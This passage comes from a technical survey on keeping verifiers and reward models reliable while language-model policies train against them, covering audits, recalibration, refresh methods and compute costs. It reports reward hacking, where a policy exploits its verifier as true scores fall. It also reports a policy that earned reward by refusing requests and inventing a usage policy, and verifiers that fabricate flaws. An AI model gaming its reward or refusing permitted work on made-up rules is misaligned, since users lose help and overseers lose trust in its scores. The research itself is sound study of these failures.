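A perfect checker gives 1 to every output that satisfies F and 0 to every other output. Its A_own is therefore 1. But successes and F-satisfying failures all score 1, so every such pair is a tie and A_cross is 0.5. The formula becomes

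AUROC = (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

| Boxed arithmetic answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed and right | 30% | 65% |
| Boxed but wrong | 12% | 33% |
| Not boxed | 58% | 2% |
| q | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| AUROC of a perfect checker | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| AUROC of the trained verifier | 0.92 | 0.51 |

(The values of q are averages over problems, so they differ slightly from what the percentages give.)

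The perfect checker still works, but the policy has learned to box its answers, so the failures that the checker could catch have almost disappeared. The trained verifier also still performed its own task well, with an A_own of 0.995. The same thing happened in an experiment on engine designs, where F was whether a design could be manufactured and M was whether its mass was close to a target. The AUROC of a perfect checker of F fell from 0.83 to 0.52.

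When q is high, the audit may provide no information about how well the verifier does its own job. If the AUROC is A, then A_own must lie between (A − q)/(1 − q) and A/(1 − q), and also between 0 and 1. Before training, an AUROC of 0.92 with q = 0.16 means that A_own is at least 0.90, but after training, an AUROC of 0.52 with q = 0.96 allows any A_own from 0 to 1.

A low AUROC can also indicate a real problem. When Cieślak and Łubiński trained a different kind of generator directly against the engine verifier, it produced designs that the verifier rated 99.99% likely to be feasible, but only 1.8% of them were feasible. The AUROC alone can't distinguish this from the harmless case.

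### When the audit prefers a worse verifier

Developers might also use the audit to choose between two verifiers of F. Suppose the first is better at its own job, with an A_own higher by Δ_own. The second has picked up some information about M, so its A_cross is higher by Δ_cross. The audit then prefers the second whenever

q > Δ_own / (Δ_own + Δ_cross)

For the engine designs, the perfect checker had an A_own of 1 and an A_cross of 0.5, while a trained verifier had 0.966 and 0.519. The trained verifier therefore scores higher in the audit when q is above 0.034/(0.034 + 0.019) = 0.64. After the policy's training, q was 0.97, and the perfect checker scored 0.515 in the audit and the trained verifier 0.532. There was no such threshold for the boxed answers, because the trained verifier's A_cross was 0.489, slightly lower than the perfect checker's.

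A verifier does best on this audit when its score is the best available prediction of overall success. A developer who keeps selecting verifiers by this audit gradually replaces a check of F with a general guess about the outcome.

Cieślak and Łubiński also found the effect in ordinary text, using comments labelled by emotion. F was the absence of annoyance and M the absence of gratitude. A verifier specialised in annoyance detected it with an AUROC of 0.679 but scored only 0.442 in the audit. A verifier that mixed in information about gratitude was worse at detecting annoyance (0.570) but scored 0.681 in the audit. The researchers chose this pair of emotions after the fact as a case with a high q, so this result doesn't show how common the problem is.

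### How a refresh can damage a working verifier

Retraining a verifier because of a misleading audit can make it worse in two ways. If the new labels record overall success, the verifier learns to treat some outputs as wrong even though they satisfy F. If the policy now rarely breaks F, the new data contains few examples of outputs that break it, even if the labels are about F alone.

Cieślak and Łubiński separated the two effects in a study of pipelines for processing heart recordings. Language models proposed the pipelines, and F required each one to fit a device's limits on time and memory. The verifiers were small neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. The table shows how well the verifiers ranked the original policies' outputs by F after different kinds of refresh.

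| Refresh data | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refresh | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New outputs, labels for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New outputs, labels for F | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| New outputs and old outputs, labels for F | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Refreshing verifiers on overall success also made them worse at judging outputs from Gemma, a model that had played no part in the refresh. Their AUROCs on those outputs were between 0.49 and 0.71. When these verifiers filtered 16 candidate pipelines before the final choice, the share of chosen pipelines that broke the device's limits rose by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points.

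A rule to refresh the verifier whenever the audit's AUROC fell by 0.05 would have triggered a refresh in all four cases, although all four verifiers were still perfect. After the refresh, the audit's AUROC rose in two cases and fell in two. The researchers had predicted a rise for Phi, and this was the only one of their six preregistered predictions to fail.

### Auditing a verifier on the failures it should catch

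Experts record which condition each failure breaks, and the developer computes the AUROC using only the successes and the failures that break condition F. The developer also keeps those failures in the data for every later update.

This audit needs many labels when the policy is good. At q = 0.95, only about five of 100 labelled failures break F. In Cieślak and Łubiński's tests, the typical error of the estimated A_own was about 0.2 divided by the square root of the number of such failures, which is roughly 0.1 for five. At q = 0.16, the same 100 labels would include about 84 such failures, and the error would be about 0.02.

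Stored failures can fill the gap. The developer mixes them into test sets at two known values of q and solves for the two unknowns. If the AUROC is 0.90 at q = 0.2 and 0.60 at q = 0.8, then

0.8·A_own + 0.2·A_cross = 0.90
0.2·A_own + 0.8·A_cross = 0.60

The solution is A_own = 1 and A_cross = 0.5, so the verifier is perfect at its own job. In the heart-recording study, the typical error with this spacing between the two values of q was 0.01 to 0.02. Both test sets have to draw on the same pool of outputs. Two checkpoints of a policy are unsuitable because the outputs of each kind may also have changed. An older policy's errors are also often easier to catch, so testing on stored failures can show that a verifier can still detect the errors it used to catch, but not that it can detect the current policy's errors.

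None of this applies to a verifier meant to estimate overall correctness, because overall success is the right comparison for it. Its AUROC may still fall only because the policy has stopped making easy mistakes, but an expert who relies on the scores should know about that fall. Developers also avoid the problem if they have reliable labels for F and test the verifier against them directly. The problem mainly affects systems that score each rubric item separately and audit the items against the final result. Cieślak and Łubiński refreshed only small verifiers, so the size of the damage for a large language model is unknown.

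Some warning signs can be detected without expert labels. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the first and latest checkpoints with both the verifier used in training and a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against. If the average score rises by 0.20 on the training verifier and by 0.05 on the panel, only a quarter of the gain shows up in the panel's scores, assuming both sets of scores use comparable scales. This comparison misses any errors that the panel shares with the training verifier, so it can supplement an expert audit but not replace one.

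### Recalibrating on a hundred fresh labels

When an audit finds a problem, the fix that takes the least work is to have experts label perhaps 100 random outputs from the current policy and then refit the Platt curve. If only the base accuracy has changed, refitting the curve's shift is enough.

In Agnihotri and Kapoor's tests with 100 labels, described earlier, the correction was nearly complete for scores of single reasoning steps and partial for programming answers. Both tests used fixed outputs, so neither shows how long a correction lasts while the policy keeps training.

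A hundred labels go less far as the policy improves, because fewer of them are errors. If n labels come from a policy with base accuracy a, the standard error of the fitted shift is at least about

1 / √(n·a·(1 − a))

in log-odds. The last column of the table shows the resulting 95% range for an output whose corrected score is 0.90.

| Base accuracy | Errors expected in 100 labels | Standard error of the shift | Range around 0.90 |
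|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0.20 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.33 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| 97% | 3 | 0.59 | 0.74 to 0.97 |

At 97% accuracy, the chance that such an output is wrong could be from 3% to 26%. Refitting the slope as well adds uncertainty, so with only a few errors it is safer to change only the shift. Pooling labels from recent checkpoints also reduces noise, but the estimate then lags behind the policy.

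### Reweighting old labels

If the verifier's ranking has become worse, it has to learn something new. Old labels may still help with this if they count in proportion to how often the current policy writes similar outputs. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea, called *importance weighting*, to reward models that learn from comparisons. Their method works as follows:

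1. Train a reward model on comparisons between outputs of the starting policy π₁, then train the policy on its scores.
2. Give each old comparison between outputs y₁ and y₂ a weight that depends on how much more likely the current policy π is to write them: w = π(y₁)·π(y₂) / [π₁(y₁)·π₁(y₂)].
3. Retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, multiplying the loss on each one by its weight.
4. Continue training the policy with the new reward model, and penalise distance from the latest policy instead of from π₁.

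This weighting needs no new labels. The weighted average loss over the old outputs equals the ordinary average loss over the new ones if people's preference between two given outputs doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. For a verifier trained on single outputs labelled correct or incorrect, the weight would be π(y)/π₁(y).

Suppose outputs of a certain kind rise from 1% to 20% of everything the policy writes. An old label on such an output gets a weight of 20, and every other label gets 0.81. Among 1,000 old labels, ten then carry a fifth of the total weight. A common measure of how much information remains is

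effective number of labels = (Σw)² / Σw²

which is about 215 here. If the starting policy almost never wrote outputs of this kind, there may be no old labels on them to reweight. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's error with the same implication. The part of the bound that comes from random sampling is proportional to the largest weight divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight grows tenfold, keeping that part constant takes 100 times as many comparisons.

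The weights become extreme with long texts. If training makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, the whole output becomes about 145 times as likely. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power of 0.001 in their language experiments. This shrinks a thousandfold difference between two weights to less than 1%, so most comparisons count almost equally.

It is therefore unclear how much of their improvement comes from the weighting. In one set of runs, a policy learned to summarise posts, and a larger "gold" reward model measured how often its summaries beat the reference summaries.

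| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, with the new distance penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

The new penalty alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. These figures come from single runs, but the full method also beat standard training by about 11 points when averaged over three runs. Retraining made the reward model more accurate near the current policy in a simple two-dimensional task, where the researchers used the weights without flattening them. They didn't measure calibration, so the method's value for screening is untested.

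### Why a verifier can't refresh itself

Another way to avoid expert labels is to train the verifier on its own labels of the policy's new outputs. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* tested this on a model that creates images and also judges whether they match their prompts. It compared the model's scores with those of three outside models trained on human preferences. Agreement was measured by rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets of scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

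With a frozen verifier, the agreement mentioned earlier fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Yet the verifier's AUROC on a fixed set of images made before training stayed at 0.812, because neither the verifier nor the images changed. A developer who kept rerunning the original test would not have detected the decline.

The researchers then trained the policy for five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, the verifier labelled the policy's current images, was trained on those labels, and was frozen again. Agreement rebounded after each update and then fell, and its peak dropped steadily from 0.50 to 0.19.

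Self-labelling fails because the labels contain the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier overrates one kind of bad image, it labels those images "good", and training on those labels reinforces the error. Ackermann and colleagues also tested a method that retrains the reward model on synthetic labels for new outputs. In their summarisation task, the method averaged a win rate of 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for standard training, although its results varied widely between runs.

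A small number of outside scores helped much more. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* reports scores on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt asked for. The policy scored 0.495 before training and 0.449 after training on a frozen verifier alone. It scored 0.544 when the outside panel scored one in 16 images and the panel's scores replaced the verifier's. It scored only 0.515 when the panel scored every image, perhaps because the panel also rewards qualities that GenEval doesn't test.

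### Letting the policy's failures choose the labels

New expert labels can correct a verifier's mistakes if experts see the outputs it misjudges. *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriFine, a system that finds such outputs by using the failures of the policy, a driving model that explains its decision and predicts a path. The verifier receives the camera images and checks the policy's output against five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the action is safe and whether the explanation mentions everything relevant in the scene.

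VeriFine updates the verifier in these steps:

1. Every 150 training steps, a separate judge scores the policy on the same 2,134 scenes. This judge never changes, and it compares the policy's explanations with reference explanations that experts have checked.
2. The system looks for signs that the verifier is holding the policy back: progress over the last four checks has stalled, or the verifier's scores no longer move with the fixed judge's.
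3. An AI agent selects outputs from the latest policy on which the verifier's judgement is uncertain, inconsistent or especially consequential. The selection includes both good and bad outputs, and people score them.
4. The agent revises the verifier's scoring instructions. It keeps a revision only if agreement with people improves on the new cases without getting much worse on the old ones.
5. People examine the remaining disagreements. They can correct the verifier, clarify a criterion or change their own score.
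6. A small model learns to imitate the revised verifier and supplies the rewards for the next round of training.

The first batch had 433 scenes with outputs from the starting policy. After the update on this batch, the small verifier's scores correlated at 0.72 with human scores on a similar test set. The second batch had 179 difficult scenes, such as pedestrians entering the car's lane, with outputs from an improved policy. On a test set of this kind, the first verifier's correlation with human scores was only 0.07, and it rose to 0.74 after the second update. A third round targeted the remaining errors without adding new cases, and the correlation over both test sets rose from 0.71 to 0.82.

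The agreement value of 0.07 exaggerates how far the verifier had deteriorated, because the selection favoured outputs on which the verifier and people disagreed. The evidence for the recovery is stronger, because a separate group of annotators scored the test outputs without seeing the verifier's scores, and the researchers never used those outputs to revise the instructions.

Training with the updated verifiers also produced better policies. Each policy in the table had the same training budget and started from the same model, which scored 60.6 out of 100 with the fixed judge.

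| Verifier supplying the reward | Training examples chosen at random | Training examples chosen with the verifier's help |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Second version | 65.3 | 70.6 |
| Third version | 68.5 | 71.6 |

The column for random examples is the clearest test of the reward, because the verifier did not affect which examples the policy saw. The first version of the verifier made the policy slightly worse than at the start, while the third improved it by about eight points.

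VeriFine deliberately picks outputs that are hard to judge. This is a drawback for screening, because the error rate among the labelled cases is a poor guide to the rate among all outputs. A developer who recalibrated the verifier on those 179 cases alone would probably make it too pessimistic. Calibrating the updated verifier therefore still requires a random sample of outputs.

### Training the verifier and the policy together

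A verifier could also learn continuously instead of in occasional updates. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* with a single model that acts as both policy and verifier and trains on mathematical problems without an answer key. The model answers each problem 64 times, and the next step depends on the share of attempts that give the most common answer.

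- At 60% or more, the most common answer serves as the correct one, and both the policy and the verifier learn from it.
- Between 40% and 60%, only the policy learns from the most common answer.
- Below 40%, the verifier checks up to five candidate answers eight times each. The most common answer among those that pass more than half of their checks becomes the label for both. If none passes, the model skips the problem.

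Labels from the easy problems are used to train the verifier to judge answers to the hard ones. The verifier is also penalized more for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one.

Li and colleagues compared this with a version in which the verifier stayed frozen. The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 0.35 as the policy changed, whereas the updated verifier's fell. On AIME25, a set of competition problems, the starting policy solved 7.8% of problems per attempt. Training raised this to 9.8% with the frozen verifier and 18.2% with the updated one.

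By contrast, the image generator's verifier got worse when it shared trainable weights with the policy. Its AUROC on the fixed set of old images fell from 0.812 to 0.630. The results probably differ because the image verifier received no training of its own during those runs, so its weights changed only as a side effect of improving the policy. Li and colleagues' verifier learned from labels about its own verdicts throughout.

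Those labels were still majority votes, which are wrong whenever the policy keeps making the same mistake. A verifier trained on them would then learn to accept that mistake. The experiment supports updating a verifier as the policy changes, but it doesn't show that a verifier can do without outside labels. It also doesn't test a separate verifier, because the policy and verifier were the same model.

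### Why statistical guarantees lapse

Developers may want a guarantee instead of an estimate, for instance that the verifier will accept at most 5% of wrong outputs. *Conformal prediction* can provide one for any verifier, however poor:

1. Collect 99 wrong outputs that the verifier did not learn from, and sort them by score.
2. Set the cut-off at the fifth-highest score, and accept only outputs that score above it.
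3. The next wrong output is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It scores above the cut-off only if it takes one of the top five, which has a probability of 5%.

The third step assumes *exchangeability*, which means here that the new output comes from the same pool as the other 99, so its position in the sequence carries no information about its score. If a policy improves and its errors become more convincing, a new error is more likely than the old ones to rank near the top. The verifier might then accept 30% of wrong outputs while the calculation still gives 5%.

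Training the policy on the verifier's score makes the problem worse, because it favours errors that score highly. Wan and colleagues point out that filtering outputs by the verifier's score breaks the condition even without training, because the remaining outputs no longer come from the original pool.

*Robust* conformal methods allow for a difference between the calibration data and later data. *Online* methods keep adjusting the cut-off as new labels arrive. Wan and colleagues note that the online methods' guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning that it applies to the long-run error rate. It doesn't limit how many errors the verifier accepts in the next few hundred outputs, which may be all that a policy produces before its next update.

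The ordinary guarantee holds for a frozen policy whose tasks keep coming from the same source. A developer can stop training, collect fresh wrong outputs from that checkpoint and set a new cut-off, which remains valid until training resumes. But if the policy is right 97% of the time, experts must label about 3,300 outputs to find 99 wrong ones.

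## What it costs to keep the verifier capable

Labelling 3,300 outputs to set a single cut-off is an extreme case, but every update of a verifier takes some expert time and compute. Over a whole training run, the total is

total cost = R·(n·e + C) + N·c

Here R is the number of refreshes, n the number of expert labels in each, e the cost of one label, C the cost of retraining the verifier, N the number of outputs it judges, and c the cost of judging one output.

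### Expert labels and retraining

Difficult work takes hours to label. For the *Hard2Verify* benchmark described earlier, experts spent more than 500 hours labelling every step of 200 olympiad solutions, or more than 2.5 hours per solution. At that rate, the hundred labels for a recalibration would take more than 250 hours, although a single verdict on each whole solution would probably take less time.

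Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, report the compute used to train and run judges that reason in writing before scoring an answer. Each judge first learned to imitate a larger model's judgments, in two or three passes of about 10 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Reinforcement learning then took 20 to 40 hours on 32 GPUs, bringing the training total to 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours. To supply the rewards for one policy, the judge ran on 32 GPUs for about 120 hours, or 3,840 GPU-hours. The policy used another 32 GPUs, so the judge used half the GPUs in that run.

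Whether labelling or compute costs more depends on how long each label takes. Suppose an hour of expert time costs as much as 50 GPU-hours (for example, $100 and $2 per hour). The 250 hours of olympiad labelling then cost as much as 12,500 GPU-hours, more than twice the cost of training the judge and using it for the whole run. If each of the hundred labels took only six minutes, labelling would cost as much as 500 GPU-hours, which is less than the cost of compute.

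### Compute per judged output

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, use the common estimate that a language model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes. Reading a token takes about as many. A policy with P_g parameters therefore needs 2·P_g·T operations to write a solution of T tokens. A verifier with P_v parameters that reads the solution once and writes K critiques of T_c tokens each needs 2·P_v·(T + K·T_c). Dividing the second by the first gives

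verification cost / generation cost = (P_v / P_g) · (T + K·T_c) / T

Agnihotri and Kapoor's verifier has 26.1 billion parameters, and their policy has 1.7 billion. The verifier generates no text, so K = 0 and judging an answer takes 26.1/1.7 ≈ 15.4 times as much arithmetic as writing it. Agnihotri and Kapoor asked every question twice, with the options in opposite orders to cancel out any bias toward the first one, which doubles the ratio to about 31.

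For a generative verifier the same size as the policy, writing critiques takes most of the verification compute. If it writes sixteen 2,000-token critiques of a 1,000-token solution, verification takes (1,000 + 32,000)/1,000 = 33 times as much compute as generating the solution. The table applies the formula to other cases with the same solution and critique lengths.

| Verifier's size relative to the policy | No critique | 1 critique | 16 critiques |
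|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Equal | 1 | 3 | 33 |
| 15 times | 15 | 45 | 495 |

### Why measured costs are often lower

The formula counts arithmetic operations, not time. A model can usually read much faster than it can write, because it processes all the tokens of a finished solution in parallel but has to write a critique one token at a time.

In Agnihotri and Kapoor's training run, scoring 256 answers took 146 seconds of a 340-second step. Writing the answers and updating the policy took the other 194 seconds. An update takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as reading does, so by operation counts alone, scoring should have taken 7.7 times as long as writing and updating combined, but it took 0.75 times as long. The verifier had its own GPU, though, and ran only after the policy had finished writing, so each GPU was idle while the other worked. The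 step tied up 680 GPU-seconds, compared with about 194 without a verifier. Overlapping the two jobs would recover some of the idle time.

For a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, P should be the number used per token. The judge in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) has 116.8 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token. Adding the judge lengthened training from 8.8 hours on four GPUs to 11.7 hours on five, an increase of 33% in time and 66% in GPU-hours.

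The table compares this with other measurements from 2026. The reward-model figures come from *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), and the last two rows from *JURY-RL* (2026).

| Verifier | Training time without it | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Generative reward model | 122 s per step | 6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 122 s per step | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, judging search agents | 8.8 h per run | 33% |
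| Agnihotri and Kapoor's verifier | 194 s per step | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one answer per question | 100 s per step | 80% |
| Formal proof in Lean, one answer per question | 100 s per step | 200% at first |

The 72-billion-parameter judge added 80% overhead, even though it scored only the policy's most common answer to each of 128 questions. The overhead of the Lean checks fell during training because the system stored earlier results and could reuse them for most checks.

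Verification also takes longer on harder tasks, because failed attempts tend to be long. On the problems that Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy mostly failed, a training step took about 4 minutes with the answer key, and about 13.5 minutes when the verifier judged every answer and also looked for the first wrong step in each.

### Whether the verifier has to match the policy

If a verifier had to be as large as the policy, its cost would grow with every new generation of models. *Checking the Checkers* lists a result from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) that seems to support the need for larger verifiers. Training against a 4-billion-parameter verifier reached a score of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter one.

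The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs, each with three unit tests. The verifier read each program and predicted which tests it would pass, without running them. The researchers then ran the real tests on programs for 90 new problems. The scores below are roughly the average share of tests passed.

| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 | 0.487 |
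| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.704 | 0.652 |

In *Checking the Checkers*, the true score with the smaller verifier peaked at step 39 and then declined, although the paper calls the result a plateau. The verifier's own scores kept rising during the decline, which fits a policy exploiting its reward. Plesner and colleagues caution that the true scores and the verifier's scores come from different problems, so comparing them doesn't establish how this happened.

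The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of compute per token. The larger verifier is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, fewer than either the smaller verifier or the policy. By the compute formula, it needs 3/8 as much arithmetic per token as the policy, and the smaller verifier needs 4/8. The better verifier therefore needed more memory but less arithmetic per token. The comparison includes only one run with each verifier, and the two models may differ in more than size.

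Written reasoning can also make up for a judge's smaller size. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter policy got much higher scores from a larger "gold" judge when it was trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring than with a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly. If answers are 1,000 tokens long and the reasoning takes 2,000, the two smaller judges use about the same compute, 1.5 and 1.75 times as much as generating the answers, respectively. But the policy earned its high scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then declaring its refusal appropriate. The gold judge, like the judge used in training, wrongly scored these responses highly.

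*LongR* (2026) varied the verifier's size more systematically, though its verifier measures information gain rather than correctness. An 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 34.6 on the benchmarks after training with a 1.7-billion-parameter verifier, 36.2 with a 4-billion one and 36.8 with a 32-billion one. The paper concludes that gains beyond 4 billion are marginal. But a 4-billion-parameter policy improved more when the verifier grew from 4 to 32 billion parameters (0.64 points) than when it grew from 1.7 to 4 billion (0.35), although the increase to 32 billion was also much larger.

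A stronger policy doesn't necessarily exploit a fixed verifier faster. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge each time. A panel of three stronger models checked the rubric items that the judge began to credit during training. The share that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all three policies.

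None of these experiments supports a fixed ratio between verifier size and policy size. A verifier needs enough skill at the task to notice the policy's errors, and even the largest verifiers tested lacked that skill on the hard problems discussed earlier. Measuring the verifier's true negative rate on the current policy's outputs tests for it more directly than comparing parameter counts.

### When more solutions are a better use of compute

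The compute for critiques could also go towards more attempts at the task. Singhi and colleagues compared two ways of answering a question. In majority voting, the model writes S solutions and the most common answer wins. With a generative verifier, the model writes fewer solutions, a verifier of the same size writes V critiques of each, and the solution with the highest average score wins. The total compute is proportional to

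S·(1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a critique divided by the length of a solution. Unlike the earlier formula, this one includes the cost of generation but leaves out the cost of reading.

On competition problems from MATH, a verifier with 32 critiques per solution needed only a quarter as many solutions to match majority voting. But the critiques were up to twice as long as the solutions, so each solution took 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units of compute instead of one, and the verifier used about 16 times as much compute overall. Across different numbers of critiques, the verifier first matched majority voting at 8 times the compute. The table gives this figure for several models, along with the compute needed to beat majority voting's best result.

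| Model | Task | Compute to match voting | Compute for a gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | almost double |

The two smaller models used verifiers fine-tuned for the task, while the larger ones verified without extra training. For Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning cut the compute needed to reach the same accuracy by a factor of up to 16. The verifier helped most on hard problems, where the right answer is often not the most common one.

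Singhi and colleagues fitted how the best split between solutions and critiques changes as compute grows. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of critiques per solution as C^0.39, where C is total compute. By this fit, a developer with ten times the compute would do best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

These results are about finding a right answer, while screening checks whether a particular output is right. Majority voting can also help with screening, since the share of attempts that agree with an output can serve as its score. But it requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out most proofs and essays, and it gives high scores to mistakes that the policy repeats. The comparison also covers only verifiers that write critiques. By the earlier formula, a verifier of equal size that outputs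 only a score would only double the compute needed for each solution.

### Combining weak verifiers and distilling them

Developers can also build a strong verifier from existing weaker ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* presents Weaver, a method that combines up to 33 reward models and language-model judges and gives the more accurate ones more weight. Estimating those weights normally takes many labelled answers. Weaver infers each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree, and it needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate the base accuracy.

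This works if the verifiers' mistakes are independent, because two verifiers then agree more often than chance only to the extent that both track the truth. Let J be TPR + TNR − 1, as before, and let a be the base accuracy. For verifiers 1 and 2, the probability that both accept an output, minus the product of their separate acceptance rates, is

c₁₂ = a(1 − a)·J₁·J₂

With three verifiers there are three such equations, and solving them gives

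J₁² = c₁₂·c₁₃ / [a(1 − a)·c₂₃]

For example, if a = 0.5, c₁₂ = 0.12, c₁₃ = 0.08 and c₂₃ = 0.06, and the verifiers are better than guessing, then J₁ = 0.8, J₂ = 0.6 and J₃ = 0.4. Weaver fits equations of this kind for all pairs at once.

If verifiers 1 and 2 make some of the same errors and c₁₂ rises to 0.15, the estimates become 0.89, 0.67 and 0.36. These are too high for the two verifiers that err together and too low for the independent one. Since verifiers often share errors, a developer should check the estimated weights on some labelled outputs.

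Weaver nevertheless worked well for picking answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematical, scientific and general exam questions. Its first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average. Majority voting raised this to 72.2% and Weaver raised it to 87.7%, while a simple average of the ten top-ranked reward models reached 69.1%.

Running dozens of verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a single model with 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's scores. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy. The paper reports a 99.97% saving in compute, although its totals, 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOPs per question, differ by only 97%. Both figures can be right if almost all of the second total goes to writing the answers rather than checking them. By the compute formula, a 0.4-billion-parameter verifier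 adds 0.4/70 = 0.57% to the compute used by a 70-billion-parameter policy, which matches the increase the paper reports.

The small model's training and test answers came from the same policy and dataset, so it may need retraining when the policy or the tasks change. The test measured how well the model picks answers, so the model's scores would need a separate calibration check before use in screening.

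*DecomposeRL* (2026) replaced a 32-billion-parameter judge with eight 400-million-parameter judges as the source of rewards for training a policy to check factual claims. This cut the training run from 240 to 48 GPU-hours. Training the small judges took another 24 GPU-hours, so even if they had to be retrained before every run, the total would be 72 GPU-hours, or 70% less than before. The policy's average accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.8%, and its accuracy on each of two unfamiliar benchmarks fell by about one percentage point.

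### Checking less often

Some verifiers score partial solutions so that a search can drop bad attempts early. Chen, Lu and colleagues varied how often the verifier does this scoring in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025). In their search, the policy writes several alternative next steps for each attempt, and the verifier chooses which to keep. The policy then extends the chosen attempts without checks until the next round.

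With four alternatives and a check after every step, the policy writes four steps and the verifier scores four for each step of progress. If the verifier checks only every third step, the policy writes two single steps and then four alternatives for the third, which averages (2 + 4)/3 = 2 steps written per step of progress, and the verifier scores an average of 4/3. Checking less often therefore reduces the compute needed for both generation and verification.

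Chen and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated the solutions, verifying every third step reached about 88% on MATH-500 with a quarter of the compute needed to reach 87.5% by verifying every step. The weaker Llama-3.2-3B did best when every step was verified. At high compute budgets, a 7-billion-parameter verifier that checked every second step did better than a 1.5-billion-parameter one that checked every step.

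Screening involves only finished outputs, so the developer can reduce the verifier's work by having it judge fewer of them. If the verifier's score is not part of the reward, the developer can score a random sample during training to track the verifier's calibration, and score all outputs only when experts are about to review them.

### Starting each verifier from the latest policy

A verifier can keep up with the policy's knowledge by starting from the policy's weights. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this while training a model to write mathematical proofs. In each round they trained the verifier first, then used it as the starting point for the policy. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined the previous round's skills in writing and checking proofs. The verifier therefore kept what the policy had learned about solving problems,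 without the need to train a second model of that size from scratch.

Starting the verifier from the policy keeps it capable but makes it less independent. It is likely to share the policy's misconceptions, and models are especially likely to accept errors that they would make themselves. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) found a similar drawback in training with a second model that supplies a reward but doesn't judge correctness. For a small Qwen policy, Qwen models were less useful as the second model than the best models from other families, and a larger Qwen model brought no further gain.

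Such a verifier is also poorly suited to auditing itself, because its mistakes and the next policy's mistakes come from the same source. A developer who accepts this weakness to save compute would need experts or a verifier from another model family to do the audits.

### Replacing expert labels with automatic checks

Shao and colleagues also reduced the need for expert labels. At first, experts scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier learned to write an analysis of a proof and then predict the score. For a predicted score s′ and an expert score s, the reward was

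1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier can earn this reward in full without finding the real error, if it correctly guesses that a proof is flawed and makes up a flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the issues in an analysis exist and justify the score. They trained it on experts' ratings of some of the verifier's analyses, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the predicted scores. But the meta-verifier also produced these ratings, so some of the rise could come from analyses that get higher ratings without being better.

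Checking a reported error is easier than finding one, which allowed the researchers to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports an issue, the meta-verifier writes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
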